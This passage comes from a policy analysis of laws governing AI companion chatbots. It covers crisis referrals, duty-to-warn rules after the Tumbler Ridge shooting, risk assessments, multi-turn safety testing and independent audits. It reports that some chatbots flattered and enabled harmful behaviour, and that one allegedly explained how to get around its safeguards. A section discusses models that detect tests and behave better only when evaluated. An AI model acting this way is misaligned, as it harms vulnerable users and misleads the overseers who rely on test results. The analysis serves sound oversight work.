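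Helplines also seem to be worth reaching. Gould, Kalafat and colleagues (2007), in *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes*, assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to American helplines and found that their intent to die fell during the call. The study had no comparison group, and people who choose to phone may differ from those who refuse a chatbot's referral.

### Complying with a pop-up

Suppose a 16-year-old tells a companion app that she is thinking about suicide. The app covers the screen with a message naming the 988 crisis line and closes the chat. The operator has published its protocol and made the referral, so it has probably complied with SB 243. If the message includes a button that dials 988, the operator has a good argument that it has also met the crisis duties in Adam's Law. But the girl does not want to phone a stranger, and the app has ended the only conversation in which she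 has raised the subject.

Operators have a reason to end the chat when a user is in crisis, because doing so prevents the chatbot from saying anything worse that could later appear in a lawsuit. Other rules can cut off a user in crisis by accident. The default time limits in Adam's Law contain no exception for a crisis, so a child who first mentions suicide in the 59th minute could lose access a minute later.

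Canada's bill avoids part of this problem by requiring a service with a person available to answer. But its duty to "interrupt" could encourage operators to end conversations, because the quoted wording includes no rule for when the chatbot may resume.

The companion apps that Liao and colleagues examined became more harmful as the crisis deepened, which gives some support for ending conversations, since users might be better off if they stopped. But if a product responds well, ending the conversation removes help when the user most needs it. A legislature could therefore let a chatbot continue only if the operator has shown, in tests of whole conversations, that the chatbot remains safe after a refusal. Other chatbots would have to hand the user over to a person.

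If a chatbot continues the conversation, the law could require the operator's protocol to cover users who refuse to call for help. The chatbot might ask whether the user is in immediate danger and what makes calling difficult, then offer an alternative such as a text line or a trusted adult. Nepal and colleagues draw similar principles from programmes that teach members of the public to help someone who is suicidal. Nobody has established which kind of continued conversation works best, so the law should require a tested plan and leave the wording to the operator.

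### Why most alerts would be wrong

All of these steps depend on detection, which is hard because crises are rare. Suppose a product has one million weekly users and 0.15 percent of them are in crisis, the share OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT in October 2025. That is 1,500 people. Suppose also that the product's detector flags 90 percent of the people in crisis (90 percent sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99 percent of everyone else (99 percent specificity).

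The detector finds 1,350 of the 1,500 people and misses 150. It also flags 1 percent of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alerts, about 12 percent, are correct. The rest might come from novelists, nurses with professional questions or teenagers quoting songs. For even half of the alerts to be correct, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.87 percent.

A second check with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged users, would raise the share of correct alerts to about 92 percent. But the two checks together would miss 285 of the 1,500 people in crisis. These figures also assume that the two checks make unrelated errors, and in practice both might wrongly flag a story about suicide.

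Human review has a similar benefit but is expensive. At five minutes per alert, the 11,335 alerts would take about 945 hours a week, or the work of 24 full-time staff. ChatGPT, which had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, would need about 19,000 reviewers under the same assumptions. Operators will send reviewers only the cases that software ranks as most serious. A law that requires human review needs to specify which cases qualify, or operators will set the threshold to suit their budgets.

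The right threshold for an alert depends on what the alert triggers. An unnecessary helpline message is a minor annoyance, so a detector whose alerts are wrong nine times in ten may be acceptable for showing one. The same detector would be a poor basis for automatically contacting a parent, and a worse one for sending police to someone's home.

Threats to kill other people are probably much rarer than suicidal thoughts. If ten of the million users were planning an attack, a detector with the same accuracy would find nine of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so roughly one alert in 1,100 would be correct.

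### Notice to parents

Adam's Law sets a high threshold, a "credible and imminent threat", which should keep most of these false alarms from reaching families. The harder problem is that an operator rarely knows what happens in a child's home. The law makes an exception where notifying the family would risk serious harm to the child, but a girl who is afraid of her father may not have told the chatbot about him. A boy may be in distress because he expects his parents to reject him for being gay.

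The statute does not prescribe the notice's contents, so an operator can reduce this danger by telling a parent that the child may need urgent help without revealing what the child said. The operator must also tell the child that it is notifying the parent, and warn children with linked accounts in advance that this could happen. The advance warning is fair to children, although some will respond by saying less or opening an account that isn't linked to a parent.

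Parental notice will probably reach few families. If parents link chatbot accounts as rarely as they used Snapchat's supervision tools, operators will be able to notify a parent for about one teenager in a hundred. The direct connection to a helpline therefore matters more in practice, and a better law would require it in every imminent crisis instead of offering it as an alternative to telling a parent.

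### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June for possible links to violence, and the company had banned it without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Staff considered referring her to the police but decided that the conversations did not warrant it, CP24 (2026) reported. Citing the Wall Street Journal, the law firm Edelson, which sues AI companies, says in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police.

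She evaded the ban with a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after police had named her, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). In September, Mother Jones published details of conversations where ChatGPT alledgedly discussed a school attack with her and explained how to get around its safeguards, The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) reports. OpenAI is contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents related to the shooting, so the public cannot yet judge how specific the warning signs were.

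Supporters of a duty to warn can cite *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The operator of an AI product may have equally clear evidence that a user is dangerous. If it only closes the account, it protects itself while the user remains as dangerous as before. Without a legal duty, the operator also decides alone whether to report a user, even though others bear the consequences if it is wrong.

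Opponents argue that such a duty would turn private conversations into a source of police intelligence. Geist (2026) argued in March that identifying dangerous users would almost inevitably mean analysing private exchanges. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that the Canadian bill would probably discourage people from discussing topics like mental health, crime and extremism with chatbots, and could expose their conversations to police review.

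Research on therapy supports the concern that people would say less. Blanchard and Farber's *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"* (2020) studied 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent gave fear of practical consequences as a reason, above all involuntary hospital treatment. Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014) compared American states that adopted duty-to-warn laws for therapists at different times and estimated that mandatory laws increased homicides by 5 percent. Edwards suggests that patients may stop confiding in therapists, or that therapists may avoid dangerous patients. Other differences between the states could have affected the result, and a chatbot is not a therapist, but the study gives serious reason to worry that a duty to warn can cause deaths as well as prevent them.

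The Tumbler Ridge attack is weak evidence for more monitoring, because OpenAI's software had already found the account and employees had read the conversations. The disputed decision came afterwards, when the company applied its own threshold for contacting the police. A rule about that threshold would address the case more directly than a rule requiring operators to scan more conversations. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack, since that would have depended on how the police responded.

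Bill C-34 would require operators to publish any criteria they use for notifying the police and how often they do so. A later statutory review would consider whether to make notification compulsory. The new regulator would also issue guidelines on when to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, wants changes to the criminal law as well, but Robert Diab, a law professor, told The Canadian Press that existing offences and the bill's new duties would be enough. The bill was still before a parliamentary committee in early December 2026, and the minister responsible was open to amendments, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*.

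OpenAI now refers users to the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, even if they have not named a target, a method and a time. Trained staff review the automated flags, and the company made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). A compulsory duty to refer users would be easier to defend if it had a similarly narrow threshold and applied only after a person had read the conversation, rather than whenever software flagged it. Operators could still make mistakes like the one OpenAI may have made in June 2025, but they would have to record their reasons, and a regulator could review them.

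Police also need the whole conversation. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer who spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed on information about messages in which he allegedly discussed killing his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could show whether he was describing a plan, answering a leading question or continuing a story. Any law that requires or permits referrals should therefore require operators to hand over both sides of the conversation.

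## Requiring risk assessments and tests

An operator that writes a crisis protocol and forbids flattery still needs to test whether its chatbot follows those rules in a long conversation. From 1 July 2027, Adam's Law requires operators that admit children to complete a risk assessment before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot.

### What an operator must document

Under section 21812(a) of the chaptered text on GovBuddy, the assessment must contain:

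- a summary of the results of "any evaluation of each covered harm";
- a high-level description of the operator's methods, with citations to the research and public benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can run) that it consulted;
- a description of any tests that do not rely on public benchmarks, or a justification for using only public ones;
- a description of any child safety organisation, expert or researcher that the operator consulted when it developed new tests.

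The operator must then take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" each child safety risk in the assessment. It can write one assessment for a set of comparable chatbots, or reuse one prepared for another law if the scope and effect are substantially similar.

The covered harms are foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe and foreseeable psychological harm "to a reasonable child", highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The phrase "reasonable child" could narrow the tests, because an operator might argue that it need not examine how its chatbot affects an unusually anxious child if the same words would not distress most children. That argument is weaker for suicide or an eating disorder, since the definition of physical harm has no such limit.

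The wording has other gaps. An operator that never tested for financial harm could argue that it has no evaluation to summarise, although the law also calls the assessment "comprehensive". A chatbot already on the market on 1 July 2027 needs no assessment until its operator substantially modifies it. Operators do not have to publish the assessment or send it to the state, so parents will see only a child safety policy that describes the protections at a high level.

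### What happened to Europe's risk assessments

The EU's Digital Services Act has the longest track record of requiring risk assessments. Article 34 requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the actual and foreseeable harm from their design and use, and Article 35 requires them to mitigate it. Both duties will soon apply to ChatGPT.

| | Adam's Law | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
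| Who | Operators of any size that admit children | Services with at least 45 million monthly EU users |
| Harms | Four kinds of harm to children | Illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, civic life, minors and well-being |
| When | Before a release or substantial modification | Every year, and before adding a feature with a critical impact on risk |
| Public | No | Yes |
| Mitigation | Reasonable | Reasonable, proportionate and effective |

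Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first assessments in late 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that the assessments largely neglected the role of platform design and contained few details about the data, metrics and methods behind their conclusions.

The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) gives examples of how platforms responded to the risks of addictive or heavy use. Google acknowledged that YouTube might encourage addictive behaviour in children. In response, it listed break reminders, bedtime reminders and switching off autoplay on supervised accounts, but neither its assessment nor the audit explained how anyone had checked that these measures worked. X named heavy use as a risk for depression and self-harm, but the mitigation it cited, a ban on posts that promote suicide, does little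 about heavy use. TikTok listed its screen-time tools, which had barely reduced teenagers' use in its own test.

Readers also can't compare one company's ratings with another's. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, found that Snapchat rated severity on three levels, Pinterest on four and Meta on five, while Google used no scale. Facebook put the risk from child sexual abuse material at tier 5 before its safeguards and tier 2 after them, but gave no separate scores for probability and severity. The EU's board of national regulators could have judged which safeguards work, but its first annual overview only listed them.

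The reports have not clearly improved with repetition. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress in how the second round handled risks to elections. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta identified scam advertisements as a risk, and that risk remained largely unchanged over its first four annual reports. Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) explains that in November 2026 the Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how its feed can lead users into long runs of videos about sadness or body image. Both companies can still contest these findings.

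The duty to assess a feature before launch can similarly go unchecked until after people are harmed. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X used the chatbot Grok to undress and sexualise photos of real people, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Only afterwards did the Commission open an investigation into whether X had assessed Grok's risks and submitted a report before deploying it (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). For such a duty to prevent harm, the regulator has to check for the report at launch.

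Adam's Law improves on the European model in one respect, because it requires operators to describe their methods and explain any decision to rely only on public benchmarks. But campaigners and academics could find the faults in the European reports only because companies had to publish them, and California's assessments will not get that scrutiny. A legislature could combine the two approaches by requiring operators to publish their methods and results, and to report how often the product failed before and after they added each safeguard.

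### Building a test from simulated users

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, by Juneja and Lomidze (2026), is a useful model for a multi-turn test, which runs a whole conversation instead of a single question and answer. The researchers tested Replika as follows:

1. **Write the users.** Language models drafted descriptions of people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and of a man from the misogynistic "incel" subculture. A clinical psychologist chose the best nine.
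2. **Build a history.** Another model played each person and exchanged 40 ordinary messages with Replika about family, work and hobbies, because companion apps often treat new accounts differently.
3. **Introduce the risk.** The simulated user raised a dangerous subject and continued for up to 15 turns. A separate program checked that each message suited the character and asked for a rewrite if it did not.
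4. **Grade the replies.** GPT-5 labelled each of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful or harmless.

Replika's replies were harmful 15.2 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated the test on Character.AI, the figure was 35.7 percent of 1,586 exchanges. The average conceals large differences between subjects:

| Subject raised with Replika | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Active suicidal thoughts | 0% |
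| Passive suicidal thoughts | 6.2% |
| Withdrawing from other people | 46.9% |
| Alcohol or drug use after trauma | 56.2% |
| Making up for having eaten | 62.5% |

Replika's harmful replies appeared in conversations that sounded supportive, so a tester who typed one explicit sentence about suicide would probably have concluded that it was safe. Replika told a depressed user who was pulling away from others, "You don't need anyone else." When a user planned to skip food for a day, it promised to help. Over 90 percent of its replies supported or echoed the user. When the user had just stated a dangerous intention, 71.8 percent of those supportive replies were harmful.

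Juneja and Lomidze did not run a single-prompt test, so they cannot say how much of this harm such a test would have missed. The zero for active suicidal thoughts is also weak evidence, because it comes from only two simulated users. In the larger Singaporean test by Liao and colleagues, Replika became much more harmful once a user had a suicide plan.

### Checking the grader

Few operators could pay people to read thousands of test conversations, so a language model usually grades them and people check a sample of its labels. Juneja and Lomidze labelled 250 replies themselves and found that GPT-5 agreed with them on 86.8 percent. A grader that called every reply harmless would have done almost as well, agreeing on about 85 percent, if about 15 percent of the sample was harmful, as in the full set.

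An operator should report how many harmful replies its grader missed and how many harmless ones it wrongly flagged. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, for example, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a model to sort chatbot replies into seven types and compared its labels with their own. When the model labelled a reply as pushing back, setting a boundary or referring the user elsewhere, it was right at least 85 percent of the time. But it found only about a third of such replies, so its count was far too low.

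In both studies, researchers rather than clinicians checked the grader. This is a weakness in a test about eating disorders, because a reply that seems kind to a computer scientist may look dangerous to a therapist. It would be better to have at least two clinicians separately label the same replies, including many suspected failures. If the clinicians often disagree, the definition of harm needs work before anyone relies on the grader. Adam's Law requires operators to describe the experts they consulted but does not require them to consult any.

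### Sampling real conversations

Real users often behave in ways that the designers of simulated users don't expect. Chu and colleagues studied about 47,000 turns of real conversation, some from transcripts donated by Replika and Character.AI users and the rest from 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks. Over those four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. When the distress had no outside cause, it also became more likely to set a boundary or refer the user to outside help, and less likely to challenge what the user said. A scripted test on a new account would not show these changes.

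People who donate transcripts choose which ones to share, and the researchers gave GPT-4.1 only minimal instructions, so neither group represents ordinary customers. Operators have much better data in their own records. Adam's Law lets operators use a child's personal information when necessary to protect user safety, which should cover a safety review.

A purely random sample would waste most of the reviewers' time because, at the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, 10,000 randomly chosen users would include about 15 in crisis. An operator could instead draw most of its sample from conversations its crisis detector flagged, then add a random sample of the others to look for cases the detector missed.

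A new product has no real conversations to sample before its launch. Because Adam's Law requires the assessment only before a release, an operator could comply without comparing its predictions with what happened to users. Requiring operators to update the assessment after three or six months of use would fix this.

### How many clean conversations are enough

Suppose a chatbot fails in a share *p* of crisis conversations, for instance by encouraging the user to act. If test conversations are independent, the chance that all *n* of them go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* tests without a failure, statisticians set this chance at 5 percent and solve for *p*. The answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

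After 100 conversations without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent. An operator needs about 3,000 such conversations to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Even then, a product with a very large number of users could still cause a great deal of harm. The table applies these rates to the roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in 2025, assuming each had one such conversation.

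| Clean test conversations | Highest plausible failure rate | Highest plausible failures per week |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 12,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 120 |
| 3.6 million | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number of failures could be far lower. But after 3,000 test conversations without a failure, OpenAI could not rule out more than 60,000 failures a year. For a small app with 200 crisis conversations a year, the same result would limit the expected number to one failure every five years. A law that specifies the size of a test should therefore require larger tests for products with more users.

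In practice, 3,000 conversations usually provide weaker evidence than this, because many tests reuse a few scripts and a chatbot that handles a script well once will probably do so again. If an operator runs 25 scripts 120 times each, and results within a script have a correlation of only 0.1, a standard correction reduces the 3,000 conversations to the equivalent of about 230 independent ones. The highest plausible failure rate is then about 1 in 80. New scripts therefore add much more evidence than repeated runs.

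Grading errors also weaken the evidence. If the grader catches only 80 percent of failures, 3,000 conversations without a flagged failure show that the failure rate is below 1 in 800, rather than 1 in 1,000. If the test finds one failure, the operator needs about 4,700 conversations in total to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

### When an update needs a new assessment

Adding a voice feature or replacing the underlying model would probably count as a substantial modification under Adam's Law. But a chatbot's performance can also change while the model stays the same.

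*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) examines an advice chatbot that searched 84,000 documents before each answer. Its operator rebuilt the document database every week without reassessing the chatbot. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised the share of answers containing invented information from 3.2 to 7.1 percent on a fixed set of 500 questions, although the model had not changed. Paul and Nandy argue that such a rebuild would not clearly count as a substantial modification under the EU's AI Act. California's definition fits the case better because it refers to performance, but the operator would have had to run the 500 questions to learn that performance had changed.

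An operator can avoid this circularity by running a short, fixed test after every change and a full assessment when the results worsen by more than a stated margin. Paul and Nandy's system takes a similar approach. It compares a digital fingerprint of the database with the one from the last assessment, so it detects a rebuild even when nobody reports it, and it starts new tests within four hours. The full set of checks before a release took about 45 minutes, so lack of time is a poor excuse for skipping them. The operator should always compare against the last version it fully assessed. Otherwise a company could make twenty small changes, none of them material, and end up with a very different product.

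Operators that rent a model from another company face a harder problem, because the model may change without their knowledge. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models from five providers to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Of the four models first tested in September 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available through the same route and under the same name a year later, and its pattern of bias had changed significantly. Facchini repeated each test only once, so could not measure ordinary variation between runs. The experiment also tested investment decisions, not child safety.

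The evidence on notice is more directly useful. Facchini compared what five companies promise to do before retiring a generally available model with what they did.

| Company | Promised notice | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large |
| Anthropic | 60 days | The model tested is still in service |
| Together AI, which hosts other companies' models | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
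| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice for two companies, OpenAI and Mistral, and each gave half the notice it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for one version of Gemini to a newer one. It announced the switch in a list of changes on its website, but the model's responses did not reveal it.

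An app maker could therefore have an accurate risk assessment of a model that its users no longer reach. Facchini recommends that every response identify the model version that produced it, and that a new audit be triggered whenever a provider gives notice of a change. Lawmakers could apply both ideas to risk assessments. A yearly deadline would still be useful as a backstop, because users can find new and dangerous ways to use a product that hasn't changed.

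### Tests that a company or a model can recognise

Public benchmarks let regulators compare products, but operators can train their models to answer the benchmark questions well without making them safer in general. An operator could also repeat the test on an unchanged model until it gets a good result. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has only a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 test conversations without a failure. If the operator runs that test 20 times and reports the best run, the chance of reporting no failures rises to 64 percent. A law should make operators record every run, including the ones they abandon.

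Performance on a measured behaviour can also improve while the underlying problem gets worse. In Facchini's experiment, DeepSeek's older model gave funded founders from elite universities €30,435 more than other funded founders, and its successor reduced the gap to €9,403. But elite founders' advantage in the rate of getting funded at all rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. A regulator that tracked only the amounts would have recorded an improvement. Similarly, a chatbot that stops praising children excessively might instead use guilt to keep them talking.

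A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. The cues could include a new account, a user who repeats the same sentence, or a conversation that moves straight from greetings to suicide. Even if nobody at the company intends it, a model may learn to behave well mainly in conversations that look like tests if training rewards good behaviour mainly in those. Volkswagen deliberately designed its diesel cars to do something similar. Their software detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test.

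Testers can make it harder for a chatbot to recognize a test by using the consumer app and accounts with a realistic history, as Juneja and Lomidze did, and by varying the wording each time. They can also compare the results with real conversations. If a chatbot fails in 1 in 1,000 simulated crises but in 1 in 50 similar real ones, the simulated result is misleading, whatever the reason for the gap.

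Adam's Law requires operators to justify relying on overused benchmarks alone, which is only a mild safeguard. A regulator could go further by keeping a second set of test conversations secret and replacing part of it each year. Companies would object that they cannot challenge a test they have not seen, but releasing the retired conversations each year would let them check whether the earlier grading was fair.

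### Pass marks or reasonable mitigation

Adam's Law sets no maximum failure rate. Like a duty of care, its standard of reasonable mitigation is flexible but gives operators little guidance. If an operator finds that its chatbot encourages dieting in 8 percent of relevant conversations and reduces this to 4 percent, the operator cannot tell from the text whether it may release the product.

A fixed pass mark would settle that question in advance, but the result would depend heavily on the test. An operator could reach a 99 percent pass rate by adding easy conversations. A rule that allows no failures would also reject many good products by chance. Suppose the standard is one failure in 1,000 conversations, and a chatbot does ten times better, failing once in 10,000. It would still have about a one in four chance of failing at least once in a test of 3,000 conversations.

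Paul and Nandy propose a compromise for the EU's AI Act, which demands "appropriate" robustness without giving a number. The company sets its own pass mark and justifies it. The mark must be at least as high as both a minimum taken from a published benchmark or standard and the performance the company claims in its documentation minus a stated tolerance. If a company claims that its chatbot resists 96 percent of attempts to extract forbidden advice and allows a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the mark must be at least 94 percent, or the published minimum if that is higher. The company must still judge what is safe enough, but it has to do so in writing, where a regulator can dispute it.

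For chatbots, a legislature could set fixed limits only for a few behaviours that no operator would defend, such as giving a child instructions for suicide. The regulator would set the test, its size and the number of failures allowed. For flattery, dependence and other harms where experts disagree about the limit, operators could declare their own and show that their safeguards reduced the failure rate on conversations they had not used to develop those safeguards.

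## Requiring independent audits

Under Adam's Law, an operator writes its own risk assessment, chooses the tests in it and keeps the result. The law adds one outside check, called a child safety audit. In an independent audit, an outside party with no financial stake in the operator examines the operator's compliance. The audit's value depends on what the auditor examines and whether the auditor is free to report bad news.

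### What an audit can certify

An audit of a crisis protocol, for example, could support any of three conclusions:

- **The documents exist.** The auditor reads the protocol and confirms that it covers each step the law requires.
- **The controls operate.** The auditor draws 100 conversations that the crisis detector flagged and checks that the chatbot offered a helpline in each one.
- **The product behaves safely.** The auditor runs new conversations with simulated users and reports how often the chatbot encouraged self-harm.

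A chatbot can have good documentation and working controls and still be dangerous. Grok gave harmful replies in the Singaporean test by Liao and colleagues, but an auditor who checked only whether it detected a crisis might have been reassured.

Accountants make a similar distinction when they examine a software company's security under SOC 2, an American framework. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are well designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months, but neither type guarantees that the company's systems are safe from a breach.

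Section 21814 of Adam's Law focuses mainly on the operator's internal controls. The auditor must assess these in detail, including whether the operator has given senior staff the responsibility and power to run them. It must also report whether the operator "has established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with the law. The report must describe the operator's safeguards and document the testing of whether they work. But the auditor does not have to test anything itself, so it could confirm, without using the chatbot itself, that the operator ran 3,000 test conversations.

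### The terms in Adam's Law

The chaptered text on GovBuddy sets these terms:

- **First audit.** Operators have until 1 January 2029. One that first releases a companion chatbot after that date needs an audit before the release.
- **Later audits.** Operators need a new audit every two years, and before any substantial modification that their own risk assessment shows will increase the risk to children.
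- **Access.** The auditor may see all documentation "reasonably necessary" for its work. The operator can insist that it read the material on site and can restrict note-taking and copying.
- **Summaries.** Within 30 business days of receiving the report, the operator sends the attorney general a summary, and an officer of the company attests that it is accurate. Within 90 days the operator posts a high-level summary on its website.
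- **Full report.** The attorney general can obtain it "for cause", with redactions for trade secrets and privacy. It is otherwise confidential.
- **Size.** Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt until 2032.

The rule on riskier updates gives operators a reason to conclude that an update adds no risk, because they then avoid the cost and delay of an audit. A legislature could weaken this incentive by listing changes that always require an audit, such as a new underlying model. Two years is also a long time between audits, since an operator may replace its model several times in that period.

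The revenue exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. Many stand-alone companion apps probably earn far less than $500 million a year, and companion apps did worst in the Singaporean test. The law's definition of an operator does not mention affiliates, so a large company could try to qualify for the exemption by running its chatbot through a small subsidiary.

Operators that exclude children don't need an audit. Forlini reports that Anthropic, which does not admit users under 18, negotiated an exemption from the bill on that basis. That is reasonable if the company's age checks work, but nobody has to audit them.

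### Which version of the section applies

Adam's Law contains two versions of section 21814. The second applies if AB 1405, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on AI auditors, became law and takes effect by 1 January 2027. Otherwise, the first applies.

Newsom signed AB 1405 into law on 9 September 2026, the day before he signed Adam's Law, and it is now Chapter 178 of that year's statutes, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It sets no effective date of its own, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its ban on unregistered auditors starts two years later, but California law distinguishes the date a statute takes effect from the date a duty in it begins. The second version of section 21814 should therefore apply.

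The official digest of Adam's Law still describes a lead auditor certifying the results under penalty of perjury, but only the first version includes this certification. The second version also drops the detailed rules on auditors' independence and pay, and relies on AB 1405 instead.

| | First version, which should lapse | Second version with AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury | Auditor signs a statement that the audit followed AB 1405 |
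| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Auditor may have no tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence |
| Pay | May not depend on the results | Must be reasonable; no express ban on pay that depends on the results |
| Auditing one's own work | Not named | Banned |
| Former employees of the operator | Not named | Barred for 12 months if they worked on the subject of the audit |
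| Limits of the audit | Not named | Report must describe anything the auditor could not assess |

The duty to describe limits is valuable because an auditor who saw no conversation records, for example, would have to disclose any material gap this left in the evidence.

AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state's Government Operations Agency and submit a description of their procedures. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving the auditor a chance to respond. But the act does not require the agency to test auditors' competence, and the registry must state that registration is not an endorsement. Licensed accountants can satisfy the act's rules on independence and reports by following their profession's standards.

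An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final act forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a lenient report and apply to the company as soon as the audit ends.

The two laws also leave a gap in the first round of audits. Operators must complete these audits by 1 January 2029, the day the agency begins to issue registration numbers. AB 1405's independence rules bind only registered auditors, so they will probably not cover audits carried out in 2028. Adam's Law still defines the audit as the work of an "independent third-party auditor", and accountants must still follow their professional rules. But neither law expressly stops other firms from accepting a bonus for a clean report that year. The legislature could fix this by keeping the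 first version's independence rules in force until the registry opens.

### How the audit duty changed

Senator Steve Padilla, who also wrote Adam's Law, had already tried to require audits in SB 243. Early versions of the bill contained the requirement, but the legislature removed it after companies objected, according to a letter from the trade group TechNet in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* reports that several industry groups came to back SB 243 after winning concessions, preferring it to Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, the stricter bill that Newsom later vetoed.

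The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes Padilla's bill and its Assembly counterpart, AB 2023, as virtually identical except for their remedies. Both required annual audits under rules that the attorney general would write. By July 2026 Bauer-Kahan had joined Buffy Wicks as an author of AB 2023, and she was also pursuing AB 1405, which would regulate AI auditors in general. That month, the committee Bauer-Kahan chairs suggested that Padilla align his audit rules with AB 1405 and a related bill, SB 813.

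Business groups opposed the audits. The California Chamber of Commerce argued in April that there were too few qualified auditors, that audits need clear standards, and that the effects of technology on children are too complex for an auditing firm to judge. It wanted the legislature, not the attorney general, to define the role of audits, and it objected to letting outside researchers see the reports. TechNet argued that audits do not necessarily improve safety more than a company's own evaluations do.

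| | Version of June 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every year | Every two years, and before riskier updates |
| Rules for auditors | Written by the attorney general | AB 1405 and industry standards |
| Full report | Sent to the attorney general | Available to the attorney general for cause |
| Other readers | Prosecutors, agencies and researchers, under conditions | None named |
| Public information | Yearly report by the attorney general | Summary by each operator |
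| Smaller operators | Covered | Exempt until 2032 |

Most of these changes favoured industry, though TechNet failed to remove the audits. But the request for audits every two years also came from Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that wanted a stronger bill. Money may have mattered too, since the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) projected "major" annual costs from the attorney general's yearly report.

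The record does not show who secured which change. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists Assembly amendments on 17 and 28 August, shortly before the final vote. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in the talks with the bill's three authors, and her source would not disclose the most contentious points. OpenAI supported the final bill. It also supported AB 1405 and SB 813, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), while the Business Software Alliance opposed both because it feared audit rules unique to California.

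The Chamber's point about a shortage of auditors is weaker now that only large companies need an audit before 2032. Its point about standards is stronger, but it is a reason to write standards rather than drop audits. The final law removed the attorney general's duty to write those standards and did not assign it to anyone else.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In California, the operator chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor that reports serious problems may lose the next contract, and other operators may avoid hiring it.

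The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution for the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system in a two-year trial of 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual arrangement. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

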